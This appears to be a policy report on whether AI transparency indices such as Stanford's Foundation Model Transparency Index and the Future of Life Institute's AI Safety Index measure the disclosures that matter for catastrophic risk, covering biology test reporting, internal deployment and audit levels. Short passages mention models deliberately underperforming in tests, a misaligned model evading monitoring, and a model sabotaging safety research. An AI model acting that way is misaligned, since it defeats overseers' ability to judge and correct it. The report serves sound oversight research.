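# Do transparency indices measure the disclosures that matter for AI safety?

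## What a transparency index is and what it would mean for one to measure safety disclosures

A transparency index is a published score that compares companies item by item on how much they disclose. Social scientists have long built indices for countries, such as the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index, which ranks living standards, and Transparency International's index of perceived corruption. Since 2023 researchers and campaigners have applied the method to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). These scores do not necessarily help anyone judge catastrophic risk, which here means the chance that AI contributes to mass casualties, very large damage or a loss of human control over AI systems.

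### Who builds the models and what they publish

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its time, so the group changes. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, covers nine companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all American-owned; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China; and Mistral from France. The institute's staff chose them using a public leaderboard and continued investment, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The list therefore doesn't exactly match the frontier. For example, DeepSeek had no model among the top ten at the time of selection but was kept because of its sustained investment.

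Frontier developers publish two kinds of document that matter for safety. The first is the model report (also called a system card or model card), which describes a model, its tests and its safeguards. The tests of most interest are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Models can already break into computer systems. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50. An evaluation's result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. Testers who try only one plain prompt may record a dangerous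 model as harmless.

The other document is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared as a pilot that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

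Outsiders rely on these documents because they have little else. A customer can question a finished model, but cannot see the training data, the abandoned versions or the debate that preceded the release. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, and that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published anything about the safety tests. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model. Even a report published on time comes from a company with a stake in the results. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Governments also need this information. Rishi Bommasani, a founder of the Stanford index, argued in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023)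 that without transparency regulators "can't even pose the right questions".

Companies also have reasons to withhold information, some of them good. A full account of how a model was tested for biological weapons capabilities might help someone build such a weapon. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's argument that disclosing its training compute, together with other details, could help competitors and malicious actors reconstruct its methods. Withholding the figure protects trade secrets at least as much as it protects the public, and outsiders can't easily tell which aim motivates the company.

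Disclosure covers any information a company gives to others, whether the public, a regulator or an outsider it chooses. In a confidential disclosure, the company gives information to a regulator, government institute or outside evaluator on condition that the recipient does not publish it in full. In an audit, an independent party also checks the company's claims and practices, using information the public does not have.

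### How researchers make an index

The standard manual on indices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook defines an indicator as a measure derived from observed facts that can show relative positions in a given area. A composite indicator, or index, combines several indicators into a single number, based on an underlying model of what is being measured.

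In an index of AI companies, an indicator is usually a question with a rule for what counts as an adequate answer. Wan and colleagues give each indicator a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. For "risk thresholds", for instance, the question is whether the company discloses the levels at which it would judge a risk too high for release, high enough for extra screening, or low enough for normal use.

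After settling on the indicators, the researchers choose companies and gather documents, either by searching public sources or by asking each company to fill in a report. They score the answers, send the draft to the companies for correction, add up the points and publish. The 2025 Stanford edition took a year. In an index of countries, a statistician who lacks a school enrolment figure has to estimate it or leave it out, but a transparency index treats missing information as a finding. The Stanford researcher Kevin Klyman told Stanford HAI that if a rigorous search turns up nothing on an indicator, the company has not been transparent about it.

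For each indicator, let *x* be a company's mark, 1 if it discloses the item and 0 if it does not, and let *w* be the weight, or how much the indicator counts. The company's score is the sum of *w* times *x* over all indicators, divided by the sum of the weights. Suppose an index has five indicators: model size, electricity used in training, terms of use, results of dangerous-capability evaluations, and who inside the company can stop a release. Company A discloses the first three items and Company B the last two. With equal weights, A scores 60% and B 40%. If the index's makers triple the weights of the last two items because they concern safety, A falls to 33% and B rises to 67%, though neither company has disclosed anything new.

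Statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether to combine indicators into a single number. Supporters say that the number captures something real and, just as important, that it attracts press coverage and through it the attention of policymakers. Opponents would publish only the separate indicators, because they consider the weights arbitrary. The OECD handbook doesn't settle the dispute, and says that building an index depends more on craftsmanship than on universally accepted scientific rules. It also warns that a composite can hide serious failings in some dimensions, which is a particular problem for catastrophic risk, where one failing may be the only thing that matters.

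Indices are nevertheless meant to attract attention. In the two-page summary of its index, the Future of Life Institute says it aims to create reputational pressure. Competition may reward profit over safety, and visible, comparable grades are meant to push companies the other way. Any score that companies care about also invites gaming, which means raising the score without supplying the information or improving the practice it is meant to reflect. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which presents the first Stanford index, cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The paper also lists "transparency-washing" among the dangers, where a company talks about transparency to draw scrutiny away from what it does.

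### Transparency, openness and safety

Readers of these scores easily confuse transparency with openness and safety. Transparency means that information about a model or company is available. Openness means that anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Safety means that harm is unlikely.

Openness and transparency often go together, but not always. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, keeps its weights closed but ranked second of thirteen companies in Wan and colleagues' index. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released the weights of their flagship models and ranked in the bottom half. Outsiders can run their own tests on a downloaded model, which is valuable, but they can't learn from it how the developer trained the model or the results of the developer's own tests.

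A high transparency score does not mean that a developer's models are safe. A developer might publish every result from a test in which its model wrote working exploits for hospital software, but publishing the results would not make the model any less able to write them. Another might sell a small, harmless translation model and publish nothing about it. The first developer would deserve the higher transparency score even though it poses the greater danger. The Stanford team designed its index to work this way. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that a company that discloses heavy energy use, pay below a living wage or harmful uses by its customers still earns the points for those disclosures.

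Transparency sometimes makes safety more likely, but its effect depends on somebody reading the disclosure, understanding it and having the power to respond. Bommasani and colleagues point to Princeton researchers who exposed how advertisers track people across the web, after which some companies dropped some of the practices. They also note that organisations often do not change bad practices without public pressure or concerted government scrutiny.

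Even an index that grades safety practices directly still relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it finds it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. A company with excellent but secret precautions could look the same to graders as a company with none.

### Coverage, depth, verification and reach

An index measures safety disclosures to the extent that a company can raise its score only by giving information that would change a well-informed person's estimate of catastrophic risk. This demanding standard breaks down into four questions, which apply equally to a public scorecard, a confidential review and a legal reporting duty. Weakness on one question is hard to make up for with strength on another. For example, a detailed and carefully checked account of the wrong model is not much use. The examples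 below use an invented company, Northlake.

Coverage comes first: does the index, review or law ask for the right items?

Suppose Northlake answers every question on a scorecard about electricity use, copyright and terms of service, and earns full marks. None of the questions concerns biological weapons, so nobody learns from the scorecard that Northlake's model can help make one.

Even a carefully made index can have gaps of this kind, because the most sensitive safety matters are often hard to measure. The OECD handbook warns that index makers who ignore whatever is difficult to measure can contribute to bad policy. For example, the Future of Life Institute does not grade companies on how much they spend to protect their model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

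Depth concerns the answer. Is there enough detail to support a judgement?

Northlake reports that it tested its model for biological risk and found the risk acceptable. It does not disclose the tasks it used, the model's scores, how it elicited the model's capabilities, or the level at which it would have called the risk unacceptable.

Northlake might get the point on a yes-or-no indicator. Real reports have the same problem even when they contain numbers. Transformer cites an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for publishing its biological tests of o1-preview, but could not tell from those multiple-choice tests whether the model met OpenAI's definition of "high risk", and was not sure that OpenAI could tell either.

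Verification asks whether anyone checks that the answer is true.

Northlake writes that specialists spent 200 hours trying to get weapon instructions out of its model and failed. No outsider has seen the logs, met the specialists or repeated the attempt.

Someone scoring public documents can confirm that Northlake made the statement without confirming that it is true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation given the stakes.

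The remaining question, reach, is whether the disclosure concerns the right system at the right time.

> Northlake publishes a thorough report on the model it sells. For four months its engineers have been using a stronger model on the company's own code, but no report mentions that model.

Northlake's engineers are engaged in internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model inside its own operations, often before or without public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that this stage deserves attention because thieves can steal an unreleased model, staff can misuse it, and a model acting as an agent inside the company can itself misbehave. The essay recommends that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and offer assurances about nonpublic models, though it grants that companies need not share everything about those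 models.

An annual or half-yearly scorecard is poorly suited to tracking all this. For the Stanford index published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues assessed each company's flagship model as of May. One of their indicators covers the stages of a model's release, which can include internal use. But Google's disclosure, which they quote as an example, is a general statement that deployment "may start with testing internally". It doesn't identify which model Google's staff are currently using.

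This report examines two indices, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and three channels of confidential disclosure. The first channel is an outside evaluator's access to companies, as in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The second is testing by government institutes, which have spread to more countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The British and American institutes matter most here. The third is reporting under the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

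## What auditors, evaluators and policymakers need to know to judge catastrophic risk

Three groups of outsiders use safety disclosures to make different decisions. Evaluators test models and decide whether a result is sound. Auditors compare a company's claims with its records and decide whether to believe the claims. Policymakers decide whether a danger calls for a new law, a warning to hospitals or stronger defences against hackers, and they rarely run tests or read records themselves.

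*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) described a growing consensus that companies should report safety information to trusted people in government and industry. Experts have been slower to agree on what the reports should contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) still found little guidance on which specific facts companies should disclose about the models they use internally.

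### What it takes to read one test result

Northlake, the invented company from the previous section, writes in a model report that its new model "passed" a biology test. This could mean that the model answered well, which would be worrying, or that Northlake judged it safe. Suppose Northlake judged it safe because it answered 22 of 40 questions correctly (55%), and the company treats any score below 60% as safe.

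An evaluator would ask where the 60% threshold came from. If biology students score 60% on the same questions, and real laboratory work is much harder than a written test, a lower score is good evidence that the model can't guide a novice. If Northlake chose the figure after seeing the result, the threshold is worth very little. The human baseline, meaning how well people do on the same test, can also reverse the conclusion. A model that scores 55% is below the threshold but would still outperform professional virologists if they average 40%.

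The evaluator also has to know whether the safeguards were on during the test. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous questions, and a tester may count a refusal as a wrong answer. If the model refused 13 of the 40 questions, it got 22 of the other 27 right, or 81%. Anyone who found a way around the refusals could use the model that scores 81%. Evaluators therefore want results from a version without the safety training, often called a helpful-only model.

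Elicitation can change a score just as much. Luca Righetti, whom Transformer quoted on OpenAI's biology tests, gives an example in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Several months after GPT-4 Turbo's release, a Google security team connected it to debugging tools, and its scores on a hacking benchmark rose from 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task.

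With only 40 questions, the margin of error around 55% is about 15 points either way, so the true score of Northlake's model might be above the threshold.

### The o1-preview case

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The company's *o1 system card* rated the model a medium risk for biological weapons because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. A high rating would have meant that it could help someone with only basic training, such as an introductory university course. Under OpenAI's policy, a high rating would also have barred the model's release until safeguards had reduced the risk.

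OpenAI argued that novices would still lack hands-on laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace". It was developing a real laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory but had no results to report. In the meantime it relied on three multiple-choice tests.

Righetti's rule is that such a test can rule out a danger if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it, since a model that can't do the easier task presumably can't do the harder one. A good score on an easy test proves little about the real task, but it means the test can no longer rule out the danger.

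| Test | o1-preview before safety training | o1-preview after safety training | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 74.5% | 73.1%; 81% for the final model | About 79%, with Google |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting: details known mainly to people in the field | 69.1% | 66.7% | OpenAI gave no figure |
| Cloning Scenarios: planning how to copy and join DNA, 33 questions | 39.4% | 36.4% | 60%, with specialist software |

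The final model did about as well as the experts on ProtocolQA, so it did not clearly fail. OpenAI left out the expert score, which Righetti found in the benchmark's original paper. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell what a score of 69% on the tacit-knowledge test meant. Other difficult multiple-choice tests contain many faulty questions, and Righetti thought the model might already match experts.

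Cloning Scenarios does show a gap, but the margin of error on its 33 questions is about 17 points, and the model lacked the DNA software that the experts used. FutureHouse built the test to measure how well a model helps with professional research, so a model could fail it and still help a novice with a simpler task.

Some of the evidence favoured OpenAI. The US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview tools, including DNA software, and saw no clear effect on the cloning test. Righetti concluded that the tests couldn't settle the question, which falls well short of showing that the model was high risk. Companies that disclose little avoid this kind of criticism, and Righetti noted that other companies published much less about their methods than OpenAI did.

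Even a well-reported score may measure the wrong thing. In a comment on Righetti's article, the creator of BioLP-bench, another laboratory test, compared two older models' scores on BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA. The two tests are supposed to measure similar skills, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7% on BioLP-bench, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%.

The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous has since become less convincing. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that newer models have crossed companies' own thresholds for CBRN weapons and triggered stronger protections. Once a company concedes that its model could help someone develop such weapons, outsiders need to know much more about the model's refusals, the company's monitoring and the security of the weights.

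### A standard for reporting biology tests

Righetti's checklist for reading CBRN tests grew into a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). It sets out 28 criteria for how a model report should describe benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons. The team took comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

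The criteria fall into six groups:

- Threat: who might misuse the model, to do what, and which scores would rule the capability in or out. The company also gives a sample question.
- Construction and grading: how many questions there are, and who or what marks the answers.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the methods testers used to draw out its best performance.
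- Performance: typical scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty.
- Baseline: how people did on the same test, or why the company has no human comparison.
- Interpretation: what the company concluded, what result would have changed its mind, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

A company earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. It does not lose points for withholding a dangerous detail if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party vouches for it in the model report. The company can also black out part of a sample question, such as the name of a pathogen.

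STREAM covers only how companies report their tests. McCaslin and colleagues say that a company could comply while describing a badly flawed test, and that nobody should use the standard to decide whether a model is safe. A compliant report does let readers see the test's flaws.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard existed. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report was 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report was 5 of 19.

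Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, which leaves 23 to compare across companies. For 16 of these, at least one company partly met the criterion, which shows that companies can publish much of the missing detail. No company met the other seven. None printed a sample question, described its elicitation in full or said concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

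Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its results showed just steady improvement. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

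An easier question format probably hid o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1, on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer and reported that both scored 59%. The test's makers recommend asking for every correct answer, which is harder. When they did so, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Reed and colleagues graded only three reports, and they chose companies that were already ahead of the rest. Some competitors had published no model report, or too little to grade. All three researchers also helped write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The researchers think reporting has become more detailed over time, so their results are best read as describing early 2025.

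### Models in use before anyone outside knows

Developers usually publish a model report when the model goes on sale, and by then they may have used it internally for months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. It then gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release.

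An internal model can be riskier than the version customers get. It often has access to training systems, security controls and the company's code, and staff may use helpful-only variants. A model that misbehaves inside the company could sabotage safety research or corrupt the training of its successor.

Critics of release-based disclosure argue that a report published with the product comes too late for risks that began during internal use, and that a model that never goes on sale may never get a report. They also say that tying reports to launches encourages people to think danger starts at launch. Because a missing report would delay the launch, they add, staff are under pressure to finish it quickly, whatever its quality.

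The critics instead propose a regular report, perhaps every quarter, with extra rules for internal models that are far ahead of public ones. But a fixed schedule can also leave a model unreported for the whole time it is used only internally. If Northlake starts using a new model the day after a quarterly report and releases it six weeks later, the next report will still be seven weeks away.

Delaney and colleagues would close the gap by requiring a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Peter Wildeford told Transformer that the public deserves to hear about a new capability closer to when the company notices it.

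The case against reporting before internal use begins is that it would move the rush earlier and companies would resist describing unannounced products. Until the next report, outsiders can treat the last model's results as evidence about its successor. That works while progress is gradual and the company's protections are stronger than its current model requires, but not if AI speeds up AI research, which is also when internal models matter most.

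### Why publication is not enough

In January 2026 a group of researchers proposed regular audits of frontier developers. They argued that public information, however detailed, isn't enough to judge risk. Companies may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or release them only to selected customers. Publishing full details of the safeguards would help people break them. As models grow more complex, their answers will reveal less about how they work, and a capable model might deliberately underperform in a test.

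The proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence. Only some of this concerns catastrophic risk. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company as a whole. For example, Northlake might protect its main product well but give business partners a preview version with weaker safeguards, or secure its public service but store its model weights on a poorly guarded server.

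The researchers grade audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence a reader can place in them. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What the auditor can catch | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Anything the company conceals; abilities that take skilled elicitation |
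| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems; samples of logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Hidden models; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
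| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they wrote, level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. At that level the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, so a clean result is much weaker evidence than the word "audit" suggests.

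Audits also go out of date. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model's behaviour become outdated fastest, because people keep discovering new ways to prompt it. Findings about governance last longer, since committees and reporting lines change slowly. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of a single model would miss its successors.

Companies still need to publish their commitments and thresholds, because these give an auditor something definite to compare with the company's records. If a company claims only that it "thought about safety", an auditor has almost nothing to check.

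### Eight things outsiders need to know

Together, the standard, the proposals on internal models and the plan for audits suggest that judging catastrophic risk requires eight kinds of information. The list shows who needs each kind and in how much detail.

1. What the company's strongest model can do, whether or not it is on sale. Evaluators need test scores, exact versions and an account of where the internal model outperforms the public one. Auditors need a list of all the models and enough records of computing use to notice if one is missing. A policymaker can manage with a few sentences about a jump in ability, provided they arrive early enough to act on.

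2. How hard the testers tried to draw that ability out. Evaluators need the most detail here: prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget, and whether safeguards were on. Auditors should be able to rerun a sample of the tests. For policymakers, an independent statement that the effort was adequate will usually do. A forecast would help too. Anthropic once put a 30% chance on Claude 3 reaching at least one of its CBRN warning levels within three months as techniques improved.

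3. How the model tends to misbehave. Delaney and colleagues ask for "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting chance to do something forbidden, and for logs of misconduct in real use. Evaluators need the test set-ups and examples of the model's behaviour, as well as any sign that it knew it was in a test. Auditors need the logs. Policymakers need to know what happened, how often, and whether the model had access to anything important at the time.

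4. How well the safeguards hold up under attack. A list of safeguards is not enough. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Evaluators need access to the safeguards themselves and time to attack them. Auditors need proof that the company fixed what they found. Policymakers need to know which weaknesses remain, without instructions for exploiting them.

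5. How secure the weights are, from outsiders and from staff. This is mainly a matter for auditors, who need the access rules, the number of people at each level of access, and records of violations. Evaluators who test only the model's behaviour need little of it. Regulators should receive a confidential account, because a public one could guide a thief. Other policymakers need an independent judgement of what kind of attacker the company could stop.

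6. Which results would stop a release, and who has the authority to stop it. The thresholds and the job title of the decision-maker can be public, and all three audiences need them. Evaluators use the thresholds to interpret scores. Auditors also need the minutes and decision logs, to see whether the company followed its rules when a launch was at stake. Policymakers need to hear about any exception.

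7. What has gone wrong. Auditors need the full record of incidents, near misses included, since small failures often precede large ones. Evaluators need enough technical detail to test whether the same failure could recur. Policymakers need prompt notice of serious cases, for which some laws already set deadlines.

8. Who has checked all this, and what they were allowed to see. Evaluators and auditors need to know what access earlier reviewers had, how long they worked, who paid them and what the company withheld. For a policymaker, the essential fact is how much the reviewer took on trust. METR set a useful precedent in its 2026 pilot by stating whether redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions.

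The items depend on one another. A strong result on a safeguard test (item 4) means little if the company ran the test on a weaker model than the one its engineers use (item 1). A low capability score is only as reliable as the effort to elicit the capability. The number of items a company has disclosed, out of eight, would therefore be a poor measure of how much outsiders know.

### Where the proposals disagree

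The proposals differ most over what should be public. Reed and colleagues want many reviewers to see the details of evaluations, because the science is young and companies often test under time pressure. The assurance levels proposal predicts that confidential information will become more important over time. Delaney and colleagues divide the material by subject, with a public summary of AI misbehaviour and a confidential annex on insider threats. Charnock and colleagues divide it by level of detail, with an outline for the public and the specifics for regulators and trusted reviewers.

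Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge more of the drawbacks of disclosure than most advocates do. Disclosure could alert competitors to a new training run months before the model's release. If a company revealed that it had shifted a large share of its computing power to internal research, its competitors might speed up their own. Descriptions of a company's monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid it. Delays, rounded figures and confidentiality agreements would reduce most of these problems. No format protects a company from a regulator who objects to the practices it reports, but finding such practices is one of the purposes of disclosure.

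Another dispute is whether to start with the model or the company. Gomez and colleagues argue that tests of the model give the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but cost the most and go out of date soonest. They see reviews of systems and governance as broader and longer lasting. The January 2026 proposal goes further and treats the whole company as the most important thing to judge. A biosecurity official worried about next month's release would probably want the model's test results first, while a legislator writing a law to last ten years might prefer to know how the company makes decisions.

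Researchers define "internal model" differently. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research or writing training data, even if the public can also use it. Delaney and colleagues include unreleased models, and public models only if the company runs them internally with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. If Northlake's engineers used the ordinary public version of its model to write training code, the company would have to report it under the first definition but not the second.

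## What the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index ask

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. The latest edition seems to be from December 2025, as Bommasani and colleagues' project page still presented those results in July 2026.

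The index serves many purposes besides safety. Wan and colleagues want transparency to improve corporate governance, reduce social harms and promote competition, and they write for journalists, customers and investors as well as policymakers. A newspaper that suspects a developer of training on its articles might want to know where the data came from, while a labour researcher might want to know what data labellers earn. Stanford University's (2025) announcement of the results stressed the need for policy on training data and environmental impact.

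The index reasonably covers more than catastrophic risk, but anyone who reads the total as a safety score needs to know how many of the 100 points concern safety and how much a company has to disclose to earn them.

### How the team builds and scores the index

The indicators cover what goes into a model, the model itself and how it is used. The 34 upstream indicators cover training data, the workers who produce it, computing power, energy and cost. The 30 model indicators cover design, access, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover customers, usage policies, incidents and the company's internal accountability. Training data accounts for 20 of the 100 points, and the indicators grouped under risks account for five.

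The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer wrote their own reports. The team compiled reports on the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) from public documents. It also tried an AI search agent on these six. The agent found material the human researchers had missed, but it also returned irrelevant material, so people checked its findings and decided every score.

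Two team members independently scored each answer as 0 or 1. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion, after which the companies could contest their scores. The high agreement suggests that the rules are clear, but it is not evidence that the companies' answers are true. Every indicator is worth one point, so a figure for water use counts as much as an explanation of how the company protects its model weights.

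The team also publishes its members' ties to the industry. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025. The team says that it had finalised the scores by then and that Rishi Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI and consulted for Microsoft until 2023. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024. The Stanford centre and institute that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM came first with 95 points. The team says the partnerships had no effect on the results. Bommasani also helped write the European Union's Code of Practice, whose signatories scored 11 points higher on average than the other companies.

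### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

| Edition | Companies | Who wrote the reports | Indicators | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The Stanford team | The original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | The same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the team for the other six | 100, of which 9 unchanged | 41 | 95 |

Part of the 17-point fall came from companies disclosing less. OpenAI stopped naming the provider of its computing power, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Companies also cooperated less. Of those the team contacted, 74% wrote a report in 2024 and 30% did in 2025.

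But the indicators became harder to satisfy. The team wrote 55 new ones and changed 36. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for.

The set of companies also changed. Nine appear in both editions, and their average fell by only five or six points, to about 49. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. Most of the 17-point fall therefore comes from scoring different companies, and the smaller fall among the nine is partly due to harder questions.

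The reporting method probably lowered the average too. A company that writes its own report can reveal facts that no outsider could find. In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the team compiled averaged 25. Some of that gap may exist because companies that decline to write a report are more secretive. On six indicators that depend on material that has to be public, such as terms of use, the gap was much narrower, with averages of 4.6 and 3.5 points.

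These averages use scores of 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta, but the paper also gives 43 and 28 in a passage about members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The published data support the higher figures. The individual marks in the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), add up to 46 points (3 upstream, 17 model and 26 downstream). Meta's scores on the larger topics alone add up to 31, and the paper's overall average of 40.69 is correct only if the scores are 46 and 31. This puts Meta ninth, just behind DeepSeek, rather than eighth, the rank given in that passage.

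### Thirteen indicators that match the eight needs

This report counts an indicator as a match if it covers information that belongs under one of the eight needs in the previous section. The criterion is new because Stanford does not sort its indicators by their bearing on catastrophic risk. An indicator that covers only a list of risks or safeguards does not match, because a list does not show how serious the risks are or how well the safeguards work. An indicator can match even if a company could earn the point with an answer that gives little detail.

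Thirteen of the 100 indicators meet this criterion. Eight are model indicators, five are downstream and none are upstream. The number in brackets is how many of the 13 companies earned the point, where the published results allow a count.

| What outsiders need to know | Matching indicators |
|---|---|
| 1. What the strongest model can do | Risks evaluation (4) |
| 2. How hard testers tried to draw it out | External reproducibility of risks evaluation (1) |
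| 3. How the model tends to misbehave | Risks evaluation again |
| 4. How well the safeguards hold up | Mitigations efficacy (3); external reproducibility of mitigations evaluation (0) |
| 5. How secure the weights are | Model theft prevention measures (8) |
| 6. What would stop a release, and who could stop it | Risk thresholds (7); oversight mechanism |
| 7. What has gone wrong | Security incident reporting protocol; misuse incident reporting protocol; whistleblower protection |
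| 8. Who has checked, and what they saw | Pre-deployment risk evaluation (2); external risk evaluation (5); post-deployment coordination with government |

A looser criterion would also admit indicators that help an expert interpret this information, which would add about 18. Three cover computing power, four cover capabilities, and three cover the list of risks, the list of safeguards and the mapping between them. The rest cover release stages, special access for outsiders, bug bounties, the process for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers, safeguards in the company's own products, enforcement statistics and commitments to governments. Even with these included, 69 of the 100 points would have little to do with catastrophic risk.

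### Abilities, elicitation and misbehaviour

To earn the point for risks evaluation, a company must test its model before release, publish the results at the time of release, and give "precise quantifications" for most of the risks it has listed. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned it. Google, which published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, did not. The indicator therefore detects a failure that matters, at least on timing.

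The index is much weaker on content, because each company chooses its own list of risks. The Stanford team's example answer for companies reports attack success rates on five topics, including 0.12 for bioweapons design. These rates measure how often testers got a harmful answer out of the model, but not whether the answer would have helped anyone build a weapon, which is what an evaluator most needs to know.

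Anthropic and IBM earned the same point with very different evidence, which a reader can't see from the score alone. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 reports a trial of how much the model helps people acquire biological weapons, and results on virology questions, hacking challenges and AI research tasks. IBM gave seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87, for explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. None of these is specific to biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. IBM also labelled them as results for Granite 3.0, though the index team was assessing Granite 3.3. IBM's model may not need more than this, since the company put the total cost of its small Granite 3 model at only $10 million.

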